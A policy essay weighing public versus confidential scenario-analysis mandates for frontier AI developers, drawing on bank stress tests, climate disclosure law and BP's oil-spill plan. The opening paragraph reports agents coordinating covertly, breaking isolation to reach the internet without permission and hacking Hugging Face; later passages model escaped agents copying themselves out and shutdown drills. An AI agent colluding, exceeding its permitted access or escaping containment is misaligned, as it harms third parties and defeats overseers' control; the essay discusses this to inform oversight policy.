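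In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing one agent alone wouldn't have revealed what hundreds could do together. OpenAI might not have predicted the message board in a scenario analysis either, but it could have assumed that the isolation had failed and worked out who would notice and how quickly they could shut the agents down.

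### Comparing one developer with another

Developers already publish some information about automated research, but in forms too different to show which company has automated the most. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Google said that its staff used AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task".

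A mandate could require every developer to answer the same question, such as what it would do if a model crossed its highest capability threshold a year earlier than expected. One developer might answer that it would restrict the model to 50 named staff until it had finished a particular security upgrade. Another might say that it would review the situation and take appropriate action. Readers wouldn't need any technical knowledge to see that the first plan is better.

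Charnock and colleagues think disclosure could also improve behaviour, because developers want a reputation for the best safety practices. But they recognise that it could backfire. If a developer revealed that it was moving much more of its computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel pressure to speed up their own automated research.

### Making managers do the analysis

A company can't describe its response to a scenario until someone has decided what the response would be. Harper Ho (2026), in *Corporate Climate Governance*, points out that all the main climate disclosure regimes call for companies to include material climate risks in their risk oversight and management. She argues that the rules are already changing corporate governance norms. That claim is about what boards are expected to consider, and it doesn't establish that they decide differently.

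Writing out a scenario can also expose a bad plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* contends that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. A developer might likewise plan to shut down a dangerous model immediately, then discover while writing the scenario that the model runs the software its security team would need during the shutdown.

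In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave no developer higher than a D for "existential safety planning", according to The Guardian's *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025).

This argument gives developers a reason to do the analysis, but a weaker reason to publish it. Publication might make managers take more care because they expect criticism, but some of the most useful criticism depends on private access. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. He couldn't have done that with a public report. Publication could even make the analysis less useful if the company's lawyers wrote the scenarios instead of the engineers who would have to carry out the plan.

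## The case for confidential reports under scenarios set by a regulator

Instead of requiring public reports, a regulator could write the scenarios, receive the full answers and publish only a summary. Developers then couldn't pick mild scenarios, and they would have less reason to let their lawyers write the answers. Developers could also describe weaknesses that would help an attacker if made public. Chan and colleagues propose part of this design, with reports on automated research going to governments and auditors. The best-developed model is in banking, where the US Federal Reserve has set scenarios for large banks since 2009, although it publishes more of the results than a strictly confidential system would.

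### How a bank stress test works

A bank's capital is, roughly, what it owns minus what it owes. It absorbs losses so that depositors and other lenders don't have to. Regulators measure it as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. In its annual stress test, the Fed estimates how far this ratio would fall in a severe recession.

The Fed starts by writing the scenario. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Every bank faces the same recession, and those with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock.

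Banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Fed runs the scenario through its own models. Flannery (2019) explains in *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing* that some of these models estimate a bank's revenue after running costs, while others estimate its losses on loans, securities and trading. The difference between revenue and losses changes the bank's capital in each of nine quarters, and the Fed looks for the lowest level that capital reaches.

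Suppose a bank has $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario it earns $35 billion after costs but loses $55 billion on loans and $10 billion on trading. Its capital falls by $30 billion to $90 billion, and its ratio falls to 9%. (This ignores tax and assumes that the assets stay the same.)

The Fed turns the fall into a requirement called the stress capital buffer. It adds a year's planned dividends, say $5 billion or 0.5 points, to the 3-point fall, which gives a buffer of 3.5%. A bank's total requirement is the sum of a 4.5% minimum, this buffer, which must be at least 2.5%, and a surcharge for the largest banks, according to Particle News' *Fed sets final bank-by-bank capital requirements effective Oct 1*. With a surcharge of 1%, this bank needs 9%, or $90 billion. It has $30 billion to spare and could spend $20 billion buying back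 its own shares.

If a harsher scenario added $20 billion of losses, the buffer would rise to 5.5% and the requirement to 11%, or $110 billion. The same buyback would leave the bank $10 billion short, and the Fed's rules would then restrict its dividends, buybacks and bonuses. The scenario limits what the bank can do with its money even if its managers think the scenario is far-fetched.

The Fed's 2026 stress test covered 32 banks. It projected losses of $708 billion and a fall in the banks' combined capital ratio from 12.8% to 11.2%, with every bank staying above the minimum. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the fall in the ratio was the smallest since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020.

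### Whether the results told investors anything

The Fed publishes each bank's results, so researchers can check whether investors learned from them. They usually look for abnormal returns, the part of a share-price change that wider market movements don't explain.

The 2009 test took place during a financial panic, when investors didn't know which banks were solvent. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) studied 18 of the 19 banks tested, half of which needed more capital. Months before the results, the government made clear that it didn't plan to nationalise weak banks. Shares in those nine banks then rose abnormally, while shares in the other nine barely reacted. Investors had apparently worked out which banks were short of capital, but they didn't know by how much. When the results came out, shares did worse in banks with larger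 gaps than investors seemed to expect.

Later tests took place in calmer times. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, looked at nine disclosure dates from 2009 to 2015. They argued that averaging returns could hide the effect, because good news for one bank cancels out bad news for another, so they averaged the size of each movement over three days, regardless of direction. The tested banks' shares moved by 2.75% on average, significantly more than before the announcements, and those of large untested banks moved by 2.38%. The price of insurance against a bank's default hardly reacted after 2009. Flannery extended the share-price analysis to 2018 and reported significant effects for every later test.

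Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, were less impressed. Banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014. In 2014 the Fed also published results for two recession scenarios. Each set the path of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, so the two could easily have hurt different kinds of loan. But within each bank, loss rates by loan type in the milder scenario explained, on average, 96% of the variation in the harsher one. Bank of America's loss rates were about a quarter higher across loan types in the harsher scenario. The shares of banks with larger projected losses did not do significantly worse.

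These findings are compatible. Investors could have predicted most of a bank's loan losses and still learned something from its trading losses, or from what the Fed let it pay in dividends. Untested banks' shares also moved more if they usually tracked the shares of tested banks, which suggests that some of the news was about the whole industry. Flannery and colleagues acknowledge that few banks failed after 2009, so nobody knows how markets would react to a run of bad results.

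For AI, the 2009 study is a reason to publish more than an industry-wide summary. Investors could guess which banks were weak, but they needed a figure for each one to know how weak. The 2014 results are a warning to whoever writes the scenarios, because two scenarios can look very different on paper and still amount to the same test.

### Secrecy, predictability and gaming

Banks have mainly complained that the Fed kept its models secret. The Clearing House, a bank trade group, asked for every formula and equation. It argued that banks that can't predict their capital requirements have to hold extra capital they could otherwise lend. Flannery doubts that the surprises are large. No bank fell short of the quantitative requirements between 2014 and 2018, and in 2019 only two of 18 had to revise their plans for dividends and buybacks.

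Flannery would keep the models secret because full disclosure went badly when the US tried it. Congress required the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies, to publish its whole stress test, including the scenarios and the models' parameters. The regulator built its models on mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and didn't update them before the government took over both companies in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), who call the test "a spectacular failure", found that regular updates would have revealed serious solvency problems nearly two years before the takeover. They blamed the lack of updates on the burden of consulting the public about each change.

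Firms also adjust their business to a rule they can see. Banks once did not have to hold capital against credit lines of less than a year, so they granted many that lasted 364 days. If every bank knew that the Fed's model underestimated the losses on certain loans, they might all make more of those loans, and a single error in the model would become a risk to the whole system. To keep banks from adjusting their trading positions to the test in a similar way, the Fed has varied the date on which it applies the market shock.

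Flannery would therefore keep the test's models and market shock confidential, but he sees little harm in announcing the recession scenario early and thinks it extremely important to keep publishing detailed results for each bank. An AI regulator could similarly publish the scenario and each developer's result while keeping secret how it would test the developer's safeguards.

### The Fed opens its models

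The Fed has since proposed making its stress tests more transparent. In December 2024, bank trade groups sued it for more say over the tests. In April 2025, it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. That October, it proposed publishing its models' equations, variables and assumptions, and consulting the public on each year's scenarios and any material change to the models, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. It then froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027 while it considered the responses, so the 2026 test had no effect on any bank's capital requirement.

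The Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Suppose the bank in the example had a buffer of 3.5% one year and 5.5% the next. The new rule would average these to 4.5%, making the bank's requirement 10%, or $100 billion, which is just low enough for the $20 billion buyback to go ahead. The averaging starts in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially altering their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Wallstreetcn).

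Fed governor Michael Barr cast the vote against, warning that the changes would significantly weaken the tests. Barr (2026) had already argued in February, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, that consulting on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that the frozen buffers showed this happening. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the tests have become too hollow to set capital requirements. He would use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Barr has also favoured non-binding tests, combined with higher minimum capital, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

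Barr's worry about stagnation would be more serious for AI. Mortgages change slowly, yet an outdated model of them still failed badly. If a regulator spent a year consulting on a loss-of-control scenario, developers might release several new models before it ran the test. Companies have a fair claim to know the rules that bind them, but the regulator could meet much of that claim by consulting on its general method while remaining free to change the scenarios.

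### Climate exercises without a capital consequence

Central banks have also written scenarios for climate change, where they had far less data. In 2021 the Bank of England gave the largest British banks and insurers three scenarios: early action by governments, late action, and no additional action. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario*, the exercise covered thirty years and assumed that each firm kept its current balance sheet throughout. Firms also filled in a questionnaire.

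In one of the most striking results, firms indicated that without additional action, around 7% of British households, or two million homes, could have to go without insurance because of flood risk or unaffordable premiums. Green Alliance's *Bank of England's Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2022) points out that the owners might then struggle to get mortgages. An AI regulator could likewise ask developers about harm to people outside the company.

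In 2023 the Fed ran a smaller pilot in which six of the largest American banks did their own modelling of physical damage from climate change and the shift to a low-carbon economy. Their approaches "varied significantly", according to the Fed's *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights*. The banks differed partly in their access to data and their views on risk, and some used outside vendors for a physical shock that was meant to be common to all six. Setting the scenario wasn't enough to make the results comparable. In its annual stress test, the Fed avoids this problem by using its own models for every bank.

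Neither exercise changed how much capital a bank had to hold. Both central banks presented them as a way to learn and published combined results instead of a score for each firm. The Bank of England acknowledged in its *Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* that the projections were uncertain and that climate scenario analysis was "still in its infancy". According to the Federal Reserve's *Governance and Risk Management* (2024), banks in the American pilot could use models that had not been fully validated. It would have been hard to justify making a bank raise billions of dollars on that basis. The Bank of England says its exercise helped to improve firms' modelling and data, which is plausible, but the Bank was assessing its own exercise.

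### What an AI regulator would need

Loss-of-control scenarios resemble the climate exercises more than the recession test because there is little past data and no accepted model. To go further than the climate exercises did, an AI regulator would need something to measure in place of the capital ratio. Capital is unusually convenient because a dollar of it can absorb either a mortgage loss or a trading loss. But protecting a model better against theft does nothing to stop it from deceiving the people who monitor it, so the regulator would need to measure several safeguards.

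A confidential report could state how long the developer would take to shut down escaped AI agents. Suppose the regulator's scenario is that 1,000 agents escape from a test environment and need six hours to copy themselves to computers outside the company. The developer's monitoring takes two hours to raise the alarm, an executive takes three to authorise a shutdown, and engineers take two to carry it out. The total is seven hours, which is one hour too long. The regulator could then limit the developer to running 100 agents at a time until it had cut the total to, say, four hours. It could check the figures with an unannounced drill, since a developer that knew the date would make sure the executive was available.

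For a capability jump, the regulator could count the months between when a dangerous capability arrives and when the safeguard against it is complete. For misuse, it could count how many of its own testers' attacks succeeded.

A drill can establish the seven hours fairly well, but the six hours are much closer to a guess because they depend on what a future model could do. Banks have decades of loan defaults to learn from, and the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still got its estimates wrong. An AI regulator would probably have to start with exploratory tests, like those for climate, and attach automatic limits only to measures that had proved reliable. *Stress Tests and Policy* (Feldberg and Metrick, 2019) similarly recommends that, outside a crisis, bank supervisors use severe scenarios to learn about emerging risks and be wary of forcing rapid changes in capital.

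The work also takes skilled people. Peristiani and colleagues note that the 2009 test involved more than 150 supervisors, economists, lawyers and other experts from three agencies, or about eight for each bank. At that rate, testing five frontier developers would take about 40 people. That is probably too few, since the 2009 team could draw on long experience of examining banks, and an AI regulator would have to develop many of its methods from scratch. It would also compete for staff with the companies it was testing.

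These experts scrutinised each bank's first estimates, asked for additional confidential data and then made their own projections. They could also compare banks to spot implausible figures, because all the banks were tested at the same time. An AI regulator would similarly need access to unreleased models and monitoring records, and the right to run its own tests. METR has already seen unpublished evidence from a developer, but a regulator couldn't depend on companies agreeing to share it.

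Finally, the regulator would have to be able to act on a bad result. Ten banks fell short in the 2009 stress tests. They and several others raised $100 billion in shareholders' capital, and the Treasury had promised to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough privately, which made it safer to tell the public which banks were weak. A government can't give a developer a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, so the main remedy would be to restrict the model. The EU already has the power to do that, but SB 53 doesn't give California that power.

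### Who would watch the regulator

The main objection to confidential reports is that they make it easier for companies to capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. This may happen because the regulator's staff rely on the companies for information or hope to work for them. If only the regulator sees the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it is being reasonable or lenient. Confidential reports also leave Ball and Kokotajlo's concern unresolved, because voters can't debate information that only officials have.

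Bank supervisors have been too lenient before. International rules aimed to limit each bank's chance of failing in any given year to 0.1%. Yet Flannery found that from 1986 to 2011 the market value of some large American banks' shares often implied a yearly chance of default above 1%, and some banks stayed weak for years. He thinks publishing each bank's stress-test results makes it harder for supervisors to be lenient, because when they reveal a problem they also need to present a plan to fix it.

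Supporters of confidential reports could reply that only the dangerous or commercially sensitive details need to stay secret. The regulator could publish the scenario and each developer's result and response. It could also share the work with other agencies, which Peristiani and colleagues suggest may have reduced the risk of capture in 2009. Officials could publish their dissents, as Barr did when he objected that changes to the Fed's models had made the 2026 test less severe.

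I think this reply is right about how much to publish, and the history of bank tests suggests that more openness alone wouldn't prevent capture. Banks sued for more transparency and gained a bigger say over the models. But the public would find an AI test harder to judge than a bank test. Anyone can compare a scenario of 10% unemployment with the 10% that the US reached in October 2009. If an AI regulator announced that escaped agents would need six hours to copy themselves, few people outside the industry could say whether that was too generous.

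## The case against a scenario mandate

Some opponents of a scenario mandate think it would take up developers' time and money and give readers little information. Others think it would require too little and let companies look regulated while they carried on as before. Most of their arguments come from disputes over SB 53 and California's climate disclosure laws.

### Cost and speculation

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. A scenario mandate would by definition concern hypothetical harms. SB 53 already requires developers to send regular summaries of their internal risk assessments, even when nothing has changed. The Reason Foundation warns that these summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real risks unless the state analyses them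 properly. Scenario reports that nobody had time to read would make this problem worse.

Business groups have made a similar complaint about climate scenarios. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Emergency Application for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025), part of a lawsuit against two California climate laws, quotes the TCFD's own description of scenarios as "hypothetical constructs" and adds that most existing climate scenarios were meant to help policymakers study the whole world or economy. On this view, a company that has to use them to predict regulation and customer behaviour decades ahead is publishing guesses. AI developers would have less past data to base their guesses on than an oil company has.

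Cost is a weaker objection. According to the Chamber, California put the average cost of complying with the climate laws at 0.025% of a company's revenue, or $125,000 a year for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Another estimate in the case exceeded $3 million a year. A $3 million cost is 0.003% of revenue for a company that brings in $100 billion but 0.6% for one that brings in $500 million, so a fixed cost is a heavier burden for newer, smaller competitors. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would exempt the smallest of them. The Reason Foundation worries more that five or ten more states will each define a frontier model differently.

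Writing scenarios would also take staff time away from safety work, since the people best able to write a serious loss-of-control scenario are often the ones building the safeguards against it. Lawyers would then edit what they wrote, because anything a company predicts could later be quoted against it in court. After all that work, the report could contain little useful information.

### Compelled speech and SB 261

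In the United States, a mandate might also be unconstitutional. California's SB 261, signed in October 2023, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in revenue to report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The law makes the TCFD's voluntary recommendations compulsory, including scenario analysis. The court estimated that the law covers about 2,675 companies, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024, arguing that the First Amendment protects companies from having to give opinions on a subject as controversial as climate change.

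A district judge refused to block the law in August 2025. That November, before the first reports were due, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended it during the appeal. On 9 November 2026 the court held that SB 261 is likely unconstitutional in its entirety, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) reports that the three judges were unanimous about this law.

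The result depended on what kind of speech the law requires. Courts are fairly lenient about rules on commercial speech, such as advertising and product labels. They apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely pass that test.

In the same case, the court let California require large companies to report the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated those figures as facts that matter to investors and compared them to product warnings. SB 261 instead makes companies answer what the court called a "speculative and contested policy question". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge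 how climate change should influence their business models. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the law failed because California had less restrictive options, such as offering incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

The ruling is preliminary. SB 261 remains blocked, but the district court has not yet decided whether the law is unconstitutional. WilmerHale thinks further review is likely, by a larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court. The Chamber says it will seek a permanent injunction.

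If the reasoning stands, it threatens scenario reports more than most other AI disclosures. In June 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) had already advised legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgments, and to avoid making them adopt the government's framing of contested issues. The paper cites an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. Those reports would have gone to the state's attorney general in confidence, so confidentiality might not save a scenario mandate either.

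A law could probably require a developer to disclose facts about its own operations, such as how long its last shutdown drill took and who has the authority to order a shutdown. Requiring it to say how its strategy would fare if it lost control of a model would be much closer to SB 261. The questions most likely to survive in court are therefore those that least resemble scenario analysis, which is a problem for supporters of a mandate. If a regulator wrote the scenario and asked only for the results, a developer could object that the state was making it endorse an official view of a disputed risk.

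The Ninth Circuit is also considering a case about AI itself, in which Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, the district judge refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Training-data summaries are mostly factual, so a win for xAI would make a scenario mandate harder to defend, but a win for California wouldn't settle whether the state can demand predictions.

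The objection doesn't apply in the EU, and the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. But most of the leading American developers are based in California, and courts elsewhere could find the reasoning persuasive.

### Disclosure in place of regulation

The court's suggestion that California regulate emissions directly would appeal to critics who think disclosure is too weak. One of them is the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* calls the law a good first step but points out that a developer could find that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. A company could say in its safety framework, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it doesn't think they are important. A company that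 has made a stronger commitment can drop it by publishing a new policy.

A scenario report could have the same defect. A developer could comply fully with the mandate while reporting that, after a capability jump, its safeguards would be six months late and it would release the model anyway.

ARI wants a federal law to include independent verification, minimum standards that an agency can update, and emergency powers. It cites the expert report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned, which concluded from the history of tobacco that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly finds that SB 53 aligns at most partially with each of ten principles, because the law provides only "disclosure of intentions" where the principles call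 for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Not everyone would accept the framework behind these principles, but the distinction is a good one, and it applies here because a scenario report is mostly about intentions.

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's approach to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and then leaves buyers to protect themselves. But many of the likely victims of an AI disaster aren't buyers, so they can't protect themselves by declining to buy.

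Some critics go further and say that disclosure takes the place of regulation. The history of the state laws gives this some support. The vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board, and SB 53 kept none of these provisions. New York likewise dropped the original RAISE bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which ARI had presented as an improvement on SB 53.

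But both governors had objected to the stricter versions, so the alternative to disclosure may have been no law. Illinois added compulsory audits less than a year after California's governor signed SB 53. The Reason Foundation, which favors light rules, fears that if SB 53's reports turn into routine paperwork, legislators will turn to stricter regulation. An empty disclosure law might therefore hasten regulation instead of replacing it, though the record so far is too short to tell.

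### Why every company might write the same report

Both groups of opponents expect the disclosures to be boilerplate. Even diligent, honest companies would have reason to write it if vague text satisfies the rule, candour adds legal risk and readers can't tell a good analysis from a bad one.

Suppose a law tells a developer to describe how it would cope with a loss of control, and accepts any answer that mentions the subject. A specific report takes $2 million of research. It also admits to weaknesses, so there is a 5% chance that someone will use it in court and win $200 million, an expected cost of $10 million. Readers can't judge the analysis, so the developer gains nothing from it. A vague report costs almost nothing and carries no legal risk. The table shows what the developer gains or loses from each report, in millions of dollars, and how that changes with the rule. (All the figures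 are invented.)

| Change to the rule | Vague report | Specific report | What the developer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −12 | Vague |
| A certain $5 million fine for vague text | −5 | −12 | Vague |
| A safe harbour that cuts the expected legal cost to $1 million | 0 | −3 | Vague |
| Both the fine and the safe harbour | −5 | −3 | Specific |
| Readers can recognise a good analysis, and reward it with $15 million of extra business | 0 | 3 | Specific, if its plan is good |

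Without a change to the rule, a developer with an excellent plan and one with no plan would write the same vague report. Neither the fine nor the safe harbour, which shields honest forward-looking statements from lawsuits, is enough on its own, but together they make a specific report cheaper than a vague one. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be too small even with the safe harbour, because a vague report would still be $2 million cheaper. A regulator that could delay a release until it got a proper answer would have far more leverage than the fine or the safe harbour provides.

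The last row is different because it rewards only developers with good plans. The others would stay vague, and readers who knew that would treat vagueness as a bad sign, as in the unravelling result described earlier. Asking every developer the same question would help readers judge the answers, as would having an expert body grade them.

A developer with no plan can avoid the fine for vague text by writing something specific but false, a flaw the table doesn't show. The regulator would have to check whether the text is true.

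### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that organisations write for disasters they have little or no experience of handling, such as an evacuation after a nuclear accident or a huge oil spill at sea. These documents read like ordinary technical plans, and the people who write them may believe in them, but nobody has good reason to think they would work. Clarke argued that they serve mainly to persuade regulators, the public and sometimes the organisation itself that the danger is under control.

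BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico closely fits this description. BP wrote it more than a decade after the Exxon Valdez spill had exposed similar plans in Alaska. The regional plan was 582 pages long, with another 52 pages for the Deepwater Horizon rig, according to *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the rig killed eleven of its crew, and the well leaked for 87 days.

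BP had chosen a severe scenario. Bloomberg's *BP Ready for Spill 10 Times Gulf Disaster, Plan Says* (2010) reported that May that the company had told its regulator, the Minerals Management Service, it was ready for a spill more than ten times larger than the one then under way. Early estimates of the leak were too low, but BP's worst case for this well, 162,000 barrels a day, was still more than twice the peak rate of roughly 62,000 that government scientists eventually settled on.

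The government had approved BP's regional plan even though the response it described was imaginary. The plan listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them live near it. It named as a wildlife expert a professor who had died in 2005, and several of its phone numbers were wrong or out of service. Its scenarios left the beaches pristine even after a far larger spill, according to PR Watch's *BP's Government-Approved, Fake Spill Response Plan*. Worst of all, it contained nothing on how to cope with a deep-water blowout, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* by the watchdog group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility.

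The regulator also let BP skip the scenario that mattered most, a blowout. BP wrote in its March 2009 exploration plan for the well that "a blowout scenario … is not required for the operations proposed". The regulator then exempted the drilling from a public environmental review, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *"Angered" NWF President Blasts Lax Drilling Oversight*, citing the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*.

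The plans of BP's rivals were also boilerplate, despite their length and detail. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, Representative Ed Markey said that the plans of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell were virtually identical to BP's, in places word for word. Three of the four mentioned walruses, as BP's did.

Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports that staff of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded that industry and government had been completely unprepared for a major blowout, but that their response was impressive. Their plans didn't cover such a blowout, so the plans can't be what made the response good.

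Spill planning can help when spills are common. The *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill* says that the U.S. national response system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 oil spills a year. People who handle spills every week learn which equipment works and which phone numbers are out of date. Nobody had such practice with a blowout a mile underwater, just as nobody has it with a serious loss of control over AI. AI misuse may be more like an ordinary spill, since developers regularly catch people misusing their models.

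An opponent of paperwork can say the case shows that hundreds of pages of required planning achieved nothing. A supporter of public reports can reply that outsiders noticed the walruses in the plan within weeks of looking, and might have noticed them before the blowout if anyone had drawn attention to it. A supporter of confidential tests can point out that a regulator could have found the dead phone lines in an afternoon by calling them.

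The Deepwater Horizon spill probably best supports the critics who want binding standards. According to Legal Planet, the commission's staff blamed the lack of preparedness partly on years of underinvestment in containment technology. More careful readers would have noticed that BP had no proven way to stop a deep-water blowout, but BP would still have lacked the equipment. To change that, the regulator would have had to refuse permission to drill until BP could show that it had the equipment.

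### The facts in dispute

Whether to require public reports, confidential reports or none depends largely on four questions of fact.

- **Do scenario filings carry information?** If most companies' climate filings could swap names without anyone noticing, supporters of public AI reports would have to explain why theirs would turn out differently. If the filings reveal real differences between companies, the objection that such reports are costly and empty loses much of its force.
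- **Does anyone act on them?** Managers might change their plans, investors might move their money, or regulators might step in. If years of climate reports have led to little of this, a mandate would need consequences attached, as in the bank tests, or binding safety rules would be a better use of the effort.
- **Can AI scenarios be specific?** A regulator can't run a useful test, and readers can't compare answers, unless a scenario leads to something that people can check, such as the time it takes to shut down a group of agents. If experts can offer only guesses about loss of control, the reports could easily become fantasy documents.
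- **Will developers be candid?** Supporters of confidential reports assume that secrecy makes companies more honest, and supporters of public ones assume that outside criticism does. Developers already publish some accounts of their own risks, and these show how much they will admit when the law asks for little.

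## What companies put in their climate scenario filings

Critics who call climate scenario filings boilerplate are partly right. Few large companies published recognisable scenario results while reporting was mostly voluntary. Where governments made reporting compulsory, far more companies did the analysis, and regulators think the reports improved. But the same regulators still found scenarios described in a sentence or two, and lists of risks that would fit any company in the industry. In Australia, many companies apparently did detailed work but published only a summary.

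### Four ways a filing can fail

People use "boilerplate" for several problems that need different remedies. The cement maker with two kilns could fail its readers in any of these ways:

| Failure | What the cement maker does | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | It never works out what a high carbon price would cost | A legal duty, and guidance for companies new to the method |
| Generic analysis | It writes that carbon prices may rise and increase its costs, as any cement maker could | Questions about its own kilns, and a regulator that sends weak answers back |
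| Good analysis withheld | It knows it would lose $50 million at $150 a tonne, but publishes only that its strategy is resilient | Confidential reports, or legal protection for honest forecasts |
| Analysis unconnected to the accounts | It publishes the loss and says it might close the older kiln, but its accounts assume the kiln will run for 30 more years, with no explanation | A duty to explain the difference, and an auditor who reads both documents |

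When a company's filing is bland, outside readers can't tell whether its analysis was generic or it withheld the specifics. Most reviewers have read only the published reports, so they can show how little a company disclosed, but usually not why.

### Companies that published no analysis

TCFD's *2023 Status Report* (2023) provides the broadest evidence on voluntary reporting. The task force used AI software to search more than 19,000 reports from 1,365 large companies for text that matched its eleven recommended disclosures. In fiscal year 2020, 4% of the companies described how resilient their strategy was under different climate scenarios. The share rose to 9% in 2021 and to 11%, or about 150 companies, in 2022. This was the least common of the eleven disclosures in all three years.

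The same companies were reporting much more about climate overall, making an average of 3.2 of the eleven disclosures in 2020 and 5.3 in 2022. In 2022, 71% gave climate metrics and 64% described their board's oversight. Scenario analysis lagged at least partly because it is hard. In a survey of over 200 companies, nearly 90% rated this disclosure somewhat or very difficult.

The rate varied widely by company size, region and industry. In 2022 it was 16% among companies worth more than $12.3 billion and 5% among those worth less than $3.2 billion. It was 24% in Europe and 6% in North America. Energy companies had a rate of 16%, while technology and media companies had the lowest rate, 5%, probably because climate change threatens them less directly.

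These figures are rough. The software could process only English text, and it checked whether relevant passages seemed to be present. The TCFD said it had not designed the review to assess quality. Some of the reporting was mandatory, because a few countries, including Britain, had introduced rules by 2022.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets, required companies with a premium stock market listing to state whether their disclosures were consistent with the TCFD's recommendations and, if not, explain why. The FCA examined the first 171 annual reports, for 2021, and found that 76% of the companies claimed that their scenario disclosures were consistent. That was the lowest figure for any of the eleven disclosures, but still far above the rates the TCFD found using software.

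FCA staff then read the reports of 31 of these companies closely. About two-thirds reported the results of at least a qualitative scenario analysis in the year the rule took effect, compared with less than a third the year before. Those that didn't were typically the smallest, and most of them planned to do the analysis within two years.

Australia went further and made scenario analysis compulsory for its largest companies, for financial years starting in 2025. AASB's *Implementation Monitoring* (2026) covers the first reports of 33 listed companies, all of which reported a scenario analysis. Twenty-nine did the analysis in 2025, and three relied on one from 2024. The remaining company did its analysis in January 2026, just after the end of the year it was reporting on, which suggests that it timed the analysis to meet the reporting deadline more than to fit its own planning.

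Many companies also did more than the minimum. The actuarial firm Finity reviewed 26 of Australia's first reports and found that 70% of the companies used three or more scenarios, although the law requires only two (Libatique, 2026, *Finity flags inconsistencies in first mandatory climate reports*). Of the 26 companies, 24 also used scenarios to identify their risks, which the standard doesn't require.

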